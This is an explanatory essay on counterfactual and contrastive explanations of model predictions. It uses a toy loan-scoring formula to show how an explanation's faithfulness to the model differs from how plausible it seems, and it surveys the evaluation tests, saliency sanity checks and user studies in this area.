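# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations of model predictions: what it means for an explanation to be accurate about the model

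## What are counterfactual and contrastive explanations of a model's prediction?

A counterfactual explanation of a model's prediction describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the model produced one output rather than another. It might explain why the bank's model denied the loan rather than approving it, or why an image classifier labelled a photograph a crow rather than a magpie. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by their decisions.

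Both also draw on an older philosophical literature about causes and why-questions. In machine learning, researchers can usually run the model again on a different input and see the result, which philosophers could rarely do with their examples. So researchers can ask whether an explanation is true of the model, which they call its faithfulness, separately from whether anyone finds it convincing.

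### Models, scores and decisions

A model here is a function that takes a list of values for a fixed set of features and returns an output. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define a classifier as a function that assigns a class to every possible combination of feature values. Many models first return a number, called the score, and a rule then turns the score into a decision. The decision boundary is where the decision changes. With two numerical features, you could draw it as a line on a graph, with approvals on one side and denials on the other.

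A small lender model makes this concrete. It has four yes/no features, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no: $M$ (the applicant has missed a payment), $D$ (the applicant's debt ratio is above 40%), $H$ (the credit history is short) and $Z$ (the applicant lives in a flagged postcode). The score is

$$\text{score} = 0.8 \cdot \max(M, D) + 0.2 \cdot H,$$

and the lender denies the loan when the score is 0.5 or more. $Z$ appears in the lender's data but not in the formula.

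| Missed payment or debt ratio above 40% | Short credit history | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.0 | approve |
| no | yes | 0.2 | approve |
| yes | no | 0.8 | deny |
| yes | yes | 1.0 | deny |

A short credit history moves the score by 0.2 but never moves it across the threshold. The postcode flag moves nothing.

An applicant called Ana has $M=1$, $D=0$, $H=1$ and $Z=1$. Her score is $0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0$, and the lender denies her the loan. If she had not missed a payment and everything else were the same, her score would be 0.2 and the lender would approve her. A second applicant, Ben, differs from Ana only in having a debt ratio above 40% ($D=1$). He also scores 1.0, and his case is important for the question of what changing a single feature can reveal.

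A formula this short needs no explanation method. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) put it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A large neural network is too hard to understand to serve as its own explanation, so people usually rely on a post-hoc explanation. This is an explanation of an existing model that comes from a separate method or from the model itself after it has answered. Global post-hoc explanations cover the whole system, while local ones cover a single prediction. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021) observe in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* that people need local explanations when the decision boundary is too complex for a global one. The lender model is useful because it is so simple that anyone can check any explanation of Ana's denial against the formula.

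### The counterfactual sentence and the search behind it

The standard definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). They wrote it during a dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They wanted explanations that would help the person affected understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

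A counterfactual explanation has the general form "The model returned score $p$ because certain variables had the values $v_1, v_2, \dots$ If those variables had instead had the values $v_1', v_2', \dots$, and all other variables had stayed constant, the model would have returned score $p'$." For example, Ana's score from the lender was 1.0 because she had missed a payment. If she had not, and her debt ratio, credit history and postcode had been the same, her score would have been 0.2.

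The changed input that the sentence describes is called a counterfactual instance. It is valid if the model gives it the other output, and we can check this by running the model once. Ana's record with $M=0$ is valid because it scores 0.2. Her record with $H=0$ instead of $H=1$ is not valid because it still scores 0.8, so the lender would still deny her.

Usually a great many changed inputs would flip the decision, so the definition needs a way to choose. Wachter and colleagues borrow the notion of the closest possible world from the philosophy of counterfactuals and look for the smallest change that does the job. They turn this into an optimisation problem:

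$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \left(f_w(x') - y'\right)^2 + d(x_i, x').$$

Here $x_i$ is the original input, $x'$ is the candidate replacement, $f_w$ is the trained model with weights $w$, and $y'$ is the output the applicant would have liked. The squared term is a penalty that is zero when the model gives $x'$ exactly the score $y'$ and grows as the score moves away from $y'$. The term $d(x_i, x')$ measures how far the candidate is from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to that distance. When $\lambda$ is small, the solution can stay near $x_i$ and miss the target, so the problem is solved repeatedly with larger values of $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to fit fixed data, this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

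Everything then depends on what counts as far. Their preferred distance adds up the change in each feature, after dividing it by that feature's typical spread in the data:

$$d(x_i, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_{i,k} - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, the median distance of the data points from the feature's median. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies widely and more in one that hardly varies. Summing absolute differences rather than squared ones also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. For yes/no features such as the lender's, the distance can be the number of changed answers. Ana's nearest valid instance is then the one with $M=0$, because no other single change gets her approved.

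An example from Wachter and colleagues shows how much the choice of distance matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For one student with a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3, the network predicted −0.57, on a scale where 0 is the average student. They then searched for changes that would make the prediction 0, using three different distances and restricting race to its two coded values.

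| Distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| (the student's actual record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences, no scaling | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A GPA of 8.4 lies far outside the range of real grades. The search returned it because GPAs span a much narrower range than exam scores, so without scaling, even a huge jump in GPA adds little to the distance. The last row gives the sentence that the student would actually receive: with an LSAT score of 34.9, the prediction would have been average. But all three rows are valid counterfactuals for the same student and the same network. Which one is selected depends on the distance measure, which is a choice made by the person running the search, not a fact about the network. Wachter and colleagues do not see this as a problem. They think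 several different counterfactuals will often help a person more than the single closest one, and they find them by starting the search from different random points.

In the same experiment, the closest counterfactuals for two students recorded as black in the data changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores. This is evidence that the network's output depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual includes only some of the things an output depends on. Ana's counterfactual, for example, leaves out her short credit history, even though it contributed 0.2 to her score.

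The phrase "without opening the black box" in the paper's title is a claim about what the recipient needs to understand. Even this small network has 941 weights, and the student can use the sentence about the LSAT without understanding any of them. But Wachter and colleagues ran the search with ADAM, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, which follows the gradient of the function it minimises. Whoever runs that search needs the model and must compute how its output responds to small changes in the input.

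*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) still presents the definition's two parts, a changed output and a small change to the input, as the classic formulation. According to Amgoud and Cooper, most later methods also look for the closest input with a different outcome, but differ in how they define closeness.

### Why this rather than that

Contrastive explanation starts from the question a person asks. The philosopher Peter Lipton opened *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) with the view that to explain an event is to give its causes. But any event has a vast number of causes, and most of them don't explain it. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a fire caused by both oxygen and a spark, where normally only the spark explains the fire. His answer is that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", though the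 speaker may leave out the "rather than that".

Changing the "rather than" half of a why-question can change the right answer. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. If other countries had the drought too, it cannot explain why the famine struck India rather than them, and the answer may be that the Indian government had failed to stock food reserves. The "Difference Condition" in Lipton's 1990 paper requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, provided Jones did not also have untreated syphilis.

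The idea reached AI research largely through Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller concluded from them that people ask why P happened instead of Q, rather than just why P happened. Following Lipton, he calls P the fact (the output that occurred) and Q the foil (the alternative that did not). For example, he considers the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason for that too.

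Miller's running example, an imaginary arthropod classifier with a simple table of features, shows the same thing happening in a model. In the table, bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings while a fly has no stinger and two wings. "Because it has six legs" is therefore a reasonable answer to "Why a bee rather than a spider?" but doesn't answer "Why a bee rather than a fly?" Contrast also makes explanations shorter. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, a later paper that shares its title with Lipton's, imagines asking a classifier why it labelled a bird a crow instead of a magpie. Listing the beak, feathers, wings and feet would be a poor answer because a magpie has all of those. A good answer would point to the magpie's white colouring.

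Philosophers disagree about whether every explanation is contrastive. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes one camp that thinks all scientific explanations must be contrastive and another that thinks none genuinely are. Using contrast in AI requires only the weaker claim that people often have a particular foil in mind.

In his survey, Miller distinguishes the two kinds of explanation by whether the imagined difference is in the cause or the outcome. A counterfactual, in the sense that matters for causation, imagines a different *cause*, such as Ana not having missed a payment, while the foil in a contrastive explanation is a different *outcome*, such as the lender approving her. The objective of Wachter and colleagues contains both, since the search varies $x'$, the imagined cause, to reach $y'$, which is in effect the foil.

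The distinction between counterfactual and contrastive explanations is easy to miss when there are only two possible decisions. If the lender did not deny Ana, it must have approved her, so there is only one foil, and the instance with $M=0$ answers "Why did the lender deny her rather than approve her?" With more than two outputs, someone has to pick the foil, and the changes that would make Miller's classifier output "fly" instead of "bee" are not the ones that would make it output "spider". A contrastive explanation also doesn't always need an imagined input. Miller's 2018 paper distinguishes questions with a hypothetical foil from questions that compare two actual events, such as why the lender denied Ana but approved her neighbour, or why it denied her this year after approving her last year. For the second kind of question, the explanation is a difference between two actual records.

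Researchers use the two terms loosely. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, distinguishes them roughly as above, with contrastive explanations describing why one event occurred but not another, and counterfactual explanations describing what minimal change in the input would produce the contrasting output. But many researchers treat the two as closely related or even interchangeable, as *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes. *ReasonX* (2026) uses "contrastive explanation" for the instances that Wachter and colleagues call counterfactual, to avoid confusion with counterfactuals in the statistical theory of causation.

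### Attributions, rationales and self-explanations

Three other forms of explanation are alternatives to these. The most common is the feature attribution, a list of numbers, one per input feature, that are supposed to measure how much each feature contributed to the output. Ana's would have four numbers, for $M$, $D$, $H$ and $Z$.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known way of producing such a list. LIME makes many variants of the input by removing parts of it at random, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on each variant and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original. The coefficients of that formula are the attribution. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache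 as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

Another family of methods uses Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time, starting from none. The average is needed because the change generally depends on the order. SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, starts from the model's average prediction, so the values add up to the difference between that average and the output for the given input. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so these methods have to substitute something for it, such as a fixed reference value or an average over values drawn from the data.

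A rationale is a subset of the input features, without numbers attached, given as the reasons for the output. For Ana it might be $M$ alone. For a text classifier it's typically a handful of highlighted words. A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave an answer. The lender's formula can't write one, but a lender who used a language model to assess applications could ask the model why it turned Ana down and would get a fluent paragraph in reply.

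### The model and the world

"Without the missed payment, Ana would have scored 0.2" is a claim about the lender's formula, and we can check it with arithmetic. The claim can be correct even if the formula is wrong about whether Ana would repay the loan or whether people who miss payments are worse risks.

Wachter and colleagues built this separation into their definition. They adapted it from a condition in the theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Their version concerns only belief. If $S$ would not believe $p$ if $q$ were false, then $q$ explains why $S$ believes $p$, even if the belief is foolish. Their example is someone who trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust but has no bearing on whether the person is trustworthy. Similarly, a fact can explain a model's score without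 having any bearing on whether the score is right.

Advice to the applicant tends to go wrong because it mixes the two kinds of claim. White and d'Avila Garcez report an argument by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues that a person who acts to change one feature may also change others. Suppose Ana clears her missed payment by taking out another loan, and the lender removes the mark from her record. If the new loan pushes her debt ratio above 40%, then $M$ falls to 0, $D$ rises to 1, and her score is 1.0 again. The counterfactual explanation was true of the model with the other variables held constant, but Ana's new loan changed one of them.

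The postcode flag $Z$ gives the opposite case. Suppose people in flagged postcodes do repay less often, so postcode predicts default in the world. The explanation "the lender denied Ana because of her postcode" would still be false of the model, because $Z$ is not in the formula, even though Ana might find the explanation believable.

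## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful rather than convincing?

Ana might believe that the lender turned her down because of her postcode, but that isn't why the model rejected her. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on models that process text, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, while they describe faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

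An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) shows this with two extreme cases. A printout of all of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would find it plausible. Researchers could also ask people which features they would use to make the decision themselves, and present their answers as an explanation of the model. People would find this explanation very plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

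Some real systems come close to the second case. They use a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations, and nothing in its training ties its output to how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They think that if the judge believes the explanation describes the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome. An experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, described by Lyu and colleagues, shows how a user could be misled this way. The researchers trained a model to give very little attention to words like "he" and "she" while its predictions still depended on gender. A user who treated the attention weights (the numbers that set how much the model draws on each word) as an explanation would have concluded that gender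 played no part.

An explanation can also be accurate about the model even when it looks wrong. Suppose an explanation of a film-review classifier ranks "the" and "a" above "awesome". The explanation may be unfaithful, or the classifier may really rely on those words because of a quirk in its training data. If the classifier does rely on them, its developers need to see this explanation, however odd it looks.

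### Why people's opinions are not a test

Jacovi and Goldberg think that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of how good an explanation is, because people who need an explanation don't understand the model well enough to tell whether the explanation matches it. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude gold labels, the answers that human annotators mark as correct. An explanation method has to work on a model's mistakes too, and a test that relies on the right answers will favour explanations that match what people think the model *should* have done.

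They are just as wary of testing explanations by whether they help people do a task. They imagine a system that explains its answers with a heat-map, which colours each word of the input by how much it supposedly mattered. When the system's answer is correct, the heat-map highlights random content words. When the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users do better at their task because they trust the answers with sensible-looking heat-maps, which are the correct ones. But the heat-maps are false by design, since the model didn't rely on what they highlight. A green or red light next to each answer would help users just as much, and nobody would present it as a description of the model's reasoning.

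This rules out people's opinions of explanations, but not every experiment with people. If someone uses an explanation to predict what a model will do on a new input, the model's real output determines whether the prediction was right.

In practice, people often rely on the kind of check that Jacovi and Goldberg reject. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 44% had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. In the same small sample, 44% had trouble knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

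### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers had no agreed definition of faithfulness, so they invented tests for properties they thought a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions that these tests rely on and presented those assumptions as the field's working definitions, without endorsing them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. For example, a second lender could replace $\max(M, D)$ in the formula with $M + D - MD$, which always has the same value for yes/no features. A method that gave Ana a different explanation for each lender would then be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran a similar test on attention weights by training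 models to copy another model's predictions while producing different weights. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption because different sorting algorithms can produce the same ordered list by different steps.

The model assumption also implies that if an explanation can make predictions, they should match the model's. For example, someone might summarise the lender with the rule "deny anyone who has missed a payment". The rule agrees with the lender on 12 of the 16 possible applicants. The other four have a high debt ratio but no missed payment, so the lender denies them and the rule approves them. Researchers call this rate of agreement fidelity, and here it is 75%.

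According to the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. So if two similar inputs get similar outputs, their explanations should be similar too. Kindermans and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to the inputs and checking whether the explanation changed when the decision did not. In Ana's case, we could switch off her postcode flag, which affects neither her score nor the decision, and check whether her explanation stayed the same.

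But this assumption gives the wrong result for Ana and Ben, who differ in only one feature and both score 1.0. "Without the missed payment, the lender would have approved the application" is true of Ana and false of Ben, whose high debt ratio would still have led to a denial. A method that got both cases right would give different explanations for similar inputs and outputs, so it would fail the faithfulness test.

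The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. If it holds, a heat-map can be faithful, and researchers can test its faithfulness by erasure. They delete the highest-scoring words and see whether the decision changes, or delete the lowest-scoring words and see whether it stays the same. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are graded versions of this test. The assumption is false for the lender. A high debt ratio adds 0.8 to the score of someone who has never missed a payment but nothing to the score of someone who has, so no single number for the debt ratio is right for both.

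Lyu and colleagues treat several tests of this kind as necessary conditions for faithfulness, so failing one shows that a method is unfaithful, but passing them all doesn't prove that it is faithful. But Ben's case shows that even a failure is only as reliable as the assumption behind the test.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to find counterexamples showing that a method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely. An explanation of a large model is an approximation that loses information, so it will always differ from what the model does on some inputs. They suggested asking *how* faithful a method is, either for a particular model and task or in a particular region of the input space. For example, a method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions.

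The rule about missed payments shows why the region matters. It agrees with the lender on 75% of applicants overall, but on all of those whose debt ratio is 40% or less and only half of the others. Ana is in the first group, so the overall figure would understate how reliable the rule is for people like her.

Jacovi and Goldberg left open how to measure these degrees of faithfulness. Their argument also applies better to summaries of a model than to single statements about it. "Without the missed payment, Ana would have scored 0.2" is a single claim about the lender's formula, so it is either true or false rather than an approximation. We therefore need to identify the claim in an explanation before we can grade it.

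### What does a highlighted word claim?

Suppose the lender sends Ana her record with the missed payment and the short credit history highlighted. The highlighting is accurate if it means that both raised her score, but inaccurate if it means that changing either one would have got her approved, because she would still have been denied with a longer credit history. Whether the highlighting is accurate therefore depends on how Ana reads it.

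Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examine this problem for highlighted text. "Social attribution" is their term for the way people read human-like intentions into a process they observe. They list eight claims that a highlight could convey, including that the marked text supports the decision, that it is enough for the decision, and that it contains all the information behind the decision. Readers might take a highlight as evidence someone picked out after deciding, or as a summary someone prepared beforehand, and only the summary implies that the rest of the text didn't matter.

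They apply this to systems with two components, a selector that highlights some of the words and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers had considered these highlights faithful because the predictor provably had no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example in which a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, and also to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving that word as a reason. It therefore chooses "negative" because of "Iran", but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The highlight accurately shows what the predictor saw, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the system predicted "negative" because of "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have made the prediction positive.

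The selector could even encode its answer in the positions of the words it highlights, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one class and the end for another. To test this, they trained a classifier to guess a system's prediction from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On a set of news articles where random guessing would be right 25% of the time, the classifier was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the system. They acknowledge that this shows only that the predictors could have used the positions, not that they did.

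Their solution is to reverse the order. The model makes its prediction from the full text, the selector then picks out some words, and a final step checks that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. The system has then verified a more modest claim, that the highlighted words are enough to produce the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation "aligned" when the claim that readers take from it matches what the model does. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes the more general point that evidence about a model has no meaning until someone interprets it.

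People can misread numerical scores too. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each, with colours that supposedly showed each word's importance, and asked how important one of the words had been to the model. The colours were random because the experiment tested how people read heat-maps, not any particular model. The 7,500 ratings depended on the colours, but also on irrelevant things such as word length. Showing the scores as bar charts instead removed the effect of word length. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that people's ratings of a word also depended on how the neighbouring words were marked.

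We need to study readers to find out what claim they take an explanation to make. Human judgement matters to faithfulness only at this step, because whether the claim is true depends on the model alone.

### Heat-maps that look right

An experiment with image classifiers showed that judging heat-maps by eye can be badly misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so any heat-map that depends on that learning should change a lot.

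Some methods passed this test, including the plain gradient, which measures how much the class score responds to a small change in each pixel. But the heat-maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, barely changed. Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the correlation between the old and new scores, counting their signs, dropped to zero almost immediately, but someone looking at the picture would have missed the change because the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had random weights.

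In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation's heat-maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. They compare such heat-maps to the output of an edge detector, which finds the outlines in an image without using a trained model.

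Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, think the choice of images caused part of this result. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a heat-map that highlights the digit could be right for both the trained network and the random one. They put two photographs side by side in new images, such as an espresso and a baboon, with the espresso determining the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained ones, so it passed the sanity check. They still accept that a method that ignores the model can't explain it.

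Passing the test isn't strong evidence of faithfulness either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that heat-maps made from random noise easily get high scores, although they contain no information about the model. If the images are well chosen, randomisation can expose some methods that ignore the model, but it can't show that a heat-map is faithful.

The warning about appearances has held up better, and it also applies to language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into components that people hope to interpret. In many settings, automatic ratings of the components' interpretability were about the same for trained models as for models with random weights.

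### Satisfaction and prediction in user studies

Ratings can also diverge from what people have learned about a system. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested this with 127 participants and a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five features, including the person's weight and how many units they had drunk.

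Participants first guessed the app's verdict on 40 people, seeing the right answer after each guess. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group saw a causal explanation, that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group saw only that he was over the limit. Then everyone guessed the verdicts on 40 more people without feedback and rated their satisfaction and trust.

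| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted what the app would do significantly better than the control group, which got no explanation, but not significantly better than the causal group. The causal group had the lowest satisfaction and trust scores of the three, significantly lower than the counterfactual group's, even though it predicted the app's behavior at least as well as the control group.

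Warren and colleagues changed one feature until the formula's result flipped, then wrote both kinds of explanation about that feature. So the difference in satisfaction can't be due to one group getting false explanations. The counterfactual also told people the value that would have changed the result, and Warren and colleagues suggest this extra fact may be why people preferred it.

Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated insulin app. People who saw contrastive rules said they understood the system better than the control group did, but they were no better at predicting what it would do, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites the opposite result from Wang and Yin, whose counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions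 without reliably increasing their trust.

None of these studies measured faithfulness directly, since someone can fail to predict a system either because the explanation was false or because she didn't understand a true one. But the studies show that people's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor guide even to what they have understood, which makes it a worse guide to whether the explanation was true.

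### Does an explanation have to be understandable?

One could object that this puts too much weight on accuracy, since a printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue similarly that explanations are valuable only if their users can understand and act on them, and that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely sufficient. They allow an exception when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. The invented heat-maps would serve that user well enough as a signal of when to trust the system.

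The objection is right about the printout, but it shows only that an explanation has to be understandable as well as accurate, not that being understandable can make up for being false. If the lender wrongly blames Ana's postcode, plainer wording won't help her, and might make things worse by making the false reason easier to believe. Lyu and colleagues go further and say that an unfaithful explanation doesn't meet the definition of an explanation, since an explanation is meant to reveal the mechanism behind the prediction.

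The right choice is less clear when the two requirements conflict. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that summaries of a model's behaviour often give up some fidelity to be easier to use, and they think the task should determine whether that is acceptable. But claiming less can also make an explanation simpler. The statement "without the missed payment, the lender would have approved you" is entirely true, and Ana can understand it without knowing the formula. It leaves out her short credit history, but the lender could add that in one more sentence.

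## Must an accurate explanation say how the output would change if the input changed?

"Without the missed payment, the lender would have approved you" is true of Ana, and it describes how a change to her record would have changed the decision. Some researchers think every accurate explanation has to support claims like this, even one made up of numbers or highlighted words. Ben's case is hard for them to explain because he has both a missed payment and a high debt ratio, and changing either one alone would not have changed the decision. Yet it seems wrong to say that neither had anything to do with his denial.

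### Woodward's account of explanation

The philosophical case for the requirement comes mainly from James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), which White and d'Avila Garcez apply to machine learning. Most philosophers of science once thought that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the facts of the case. White and d'Avila Garcez repeat a well-known counterexample. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones regularly takes them, so we can deduce that he will too. But the pills don't explain why he avoids it, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either.

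Ana's case has the same problem. The lender denies everyone who has missed a payment and lives in a flagged postcode. Ana meets both conditions, so her denial follows from the rule. But her postcode is as irrelevant to the denial as Jones's pills are to his not being pregnant.

Woodward's alternative is that an explanation tells us what would have happened if things had been different. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, quote a summary by Woodward and Hitchcock, on which explaining something means providing the resources to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The changes in these questions are interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value while leaving the other causes of the outcome as they were. Woodward gives four conditions for an ideal intervention on a variable $X$ when the outcome is $Y$:

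1. The intervention alone determines the value of $X$.
2. $X$ therefore stops depending on its usual causes.
3. If the intervention changes $Y$, it does so only by changing $X$.
4. The intervention doesn't alter how $Y$ depends on any cause that lies off the path from $X$ to $Y$.

Running the lender's formula on Ana's record with $M$ set to 0 meets all four, but clearing the missed payment with a new loan doesn't, because the loan could also raise her debt ratio.

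For a simple system, Woodward's explanations consist of a generalisation that relates $X$ to $Y$ and a statement of the actual value of $X$. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give the actual outcome for the actual value of $X$. There must also be some intervention on $X$ that would have changed the outcome, and the generalisation must give the new outcome correctly. The lender's formula and Ana's missed payment meet these conditions. Jones's pills do not, because no change to his pill-taking would have changed the outcome. White and d'Avila Garcez also infer that a counterfactual instance explains little without a generalisation to support it.

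### Ranking changes by their real effects

Changing $Z$ never changes a score. But if people in flagged postcodes miss payments more often than others, the lender will deny them more often, and someone who only looks through past applications might list postcode as an important factor. Because a feature can correlate with a model's output without affecting it, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* that any definition of faithfulness has to include causality.

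They study models that classify texts, and the changes they consider are changes to concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. They define the effect of changing a concept $T$ from $t$ to $t'$ on a model $f$ as

$$\text{CaCE}_f(T, t, t') = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x) \mid do(T=t')\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(x) \mid do(T=t)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a text, $do(T=t')$ means that we intervene to set the concept $T$ to $t'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the texts that would result. An explanation method is *order-faithful* if, on average over datasets, it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger effect. The method doesn't have to estimate the sizes of the effects correctly.

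In the lender's case, suppose all 16 possible applicants are equally common. A missed payment adds 0.8 to the scores of the half with a low debt ratio and nothing to the others, so its average effect is 0.4. A high debt ratio also has an average effect of 0.4. A short credit history always adds 0.2, and the postcode flag adds nothing. An order-faithful method would therefore rank $M$ and $D$ joint first, then $H$, then $Z$.

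Gat and colleagues prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if the approximation errors average out to zero. To produce such an explanation, a method edits each text to change a concept, runs the model on the edited text and averages the differences in output. When the errors cancel out, the expected result equals the concept's true effect, so ranking concepts by their expected results puts them in the right order.

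The other result from Gat and colleagues concerns methods they call non-causal, which use only a record of the inputs, the model's outputs and the concept values. They show that for any such method and any process that produces the data, there is a slightly different process and a model for which the method ranks the effects of two changes in the wrong order.

The proof adds a hidden factor that determines the concept, and gives the model two extra terms, one that depends on the concept and one that depends on the hidden factor. In ordinary data the concept and the hidden factor always vary together, so the terms cancel out and the records look the same as before. Intervening on the concept breaks this connection and changes only the concept's term, which is enough to reverse the order of the true effects. A method that uses only the records gives the same ranking with or without the extra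 terms, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

This result shows only that non-causal methods can't guarantee the right order, not that they usually get it wrong. The model in the proof responds directly to the hidden factor as well as to the text, although Gat and colleagues suggest that in practice the factor could act by modifying the text. The result doesn't count against LIME or SHAP, since both run the model on altered inputs rather than relying only on a record of past data. It supports finding out what the model does when its input changes, but it doesn't favour counterfactual sentences over lists of numbers.

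Order-faithfulness also depends on the population of applicants as well as the model. If 90% of applicants had a high debt ratio, a missed payment would change the output for only 10% of them, and its average effect would be 0.08. A short credit history would then rank above a missed payment, even though the formula was the same.

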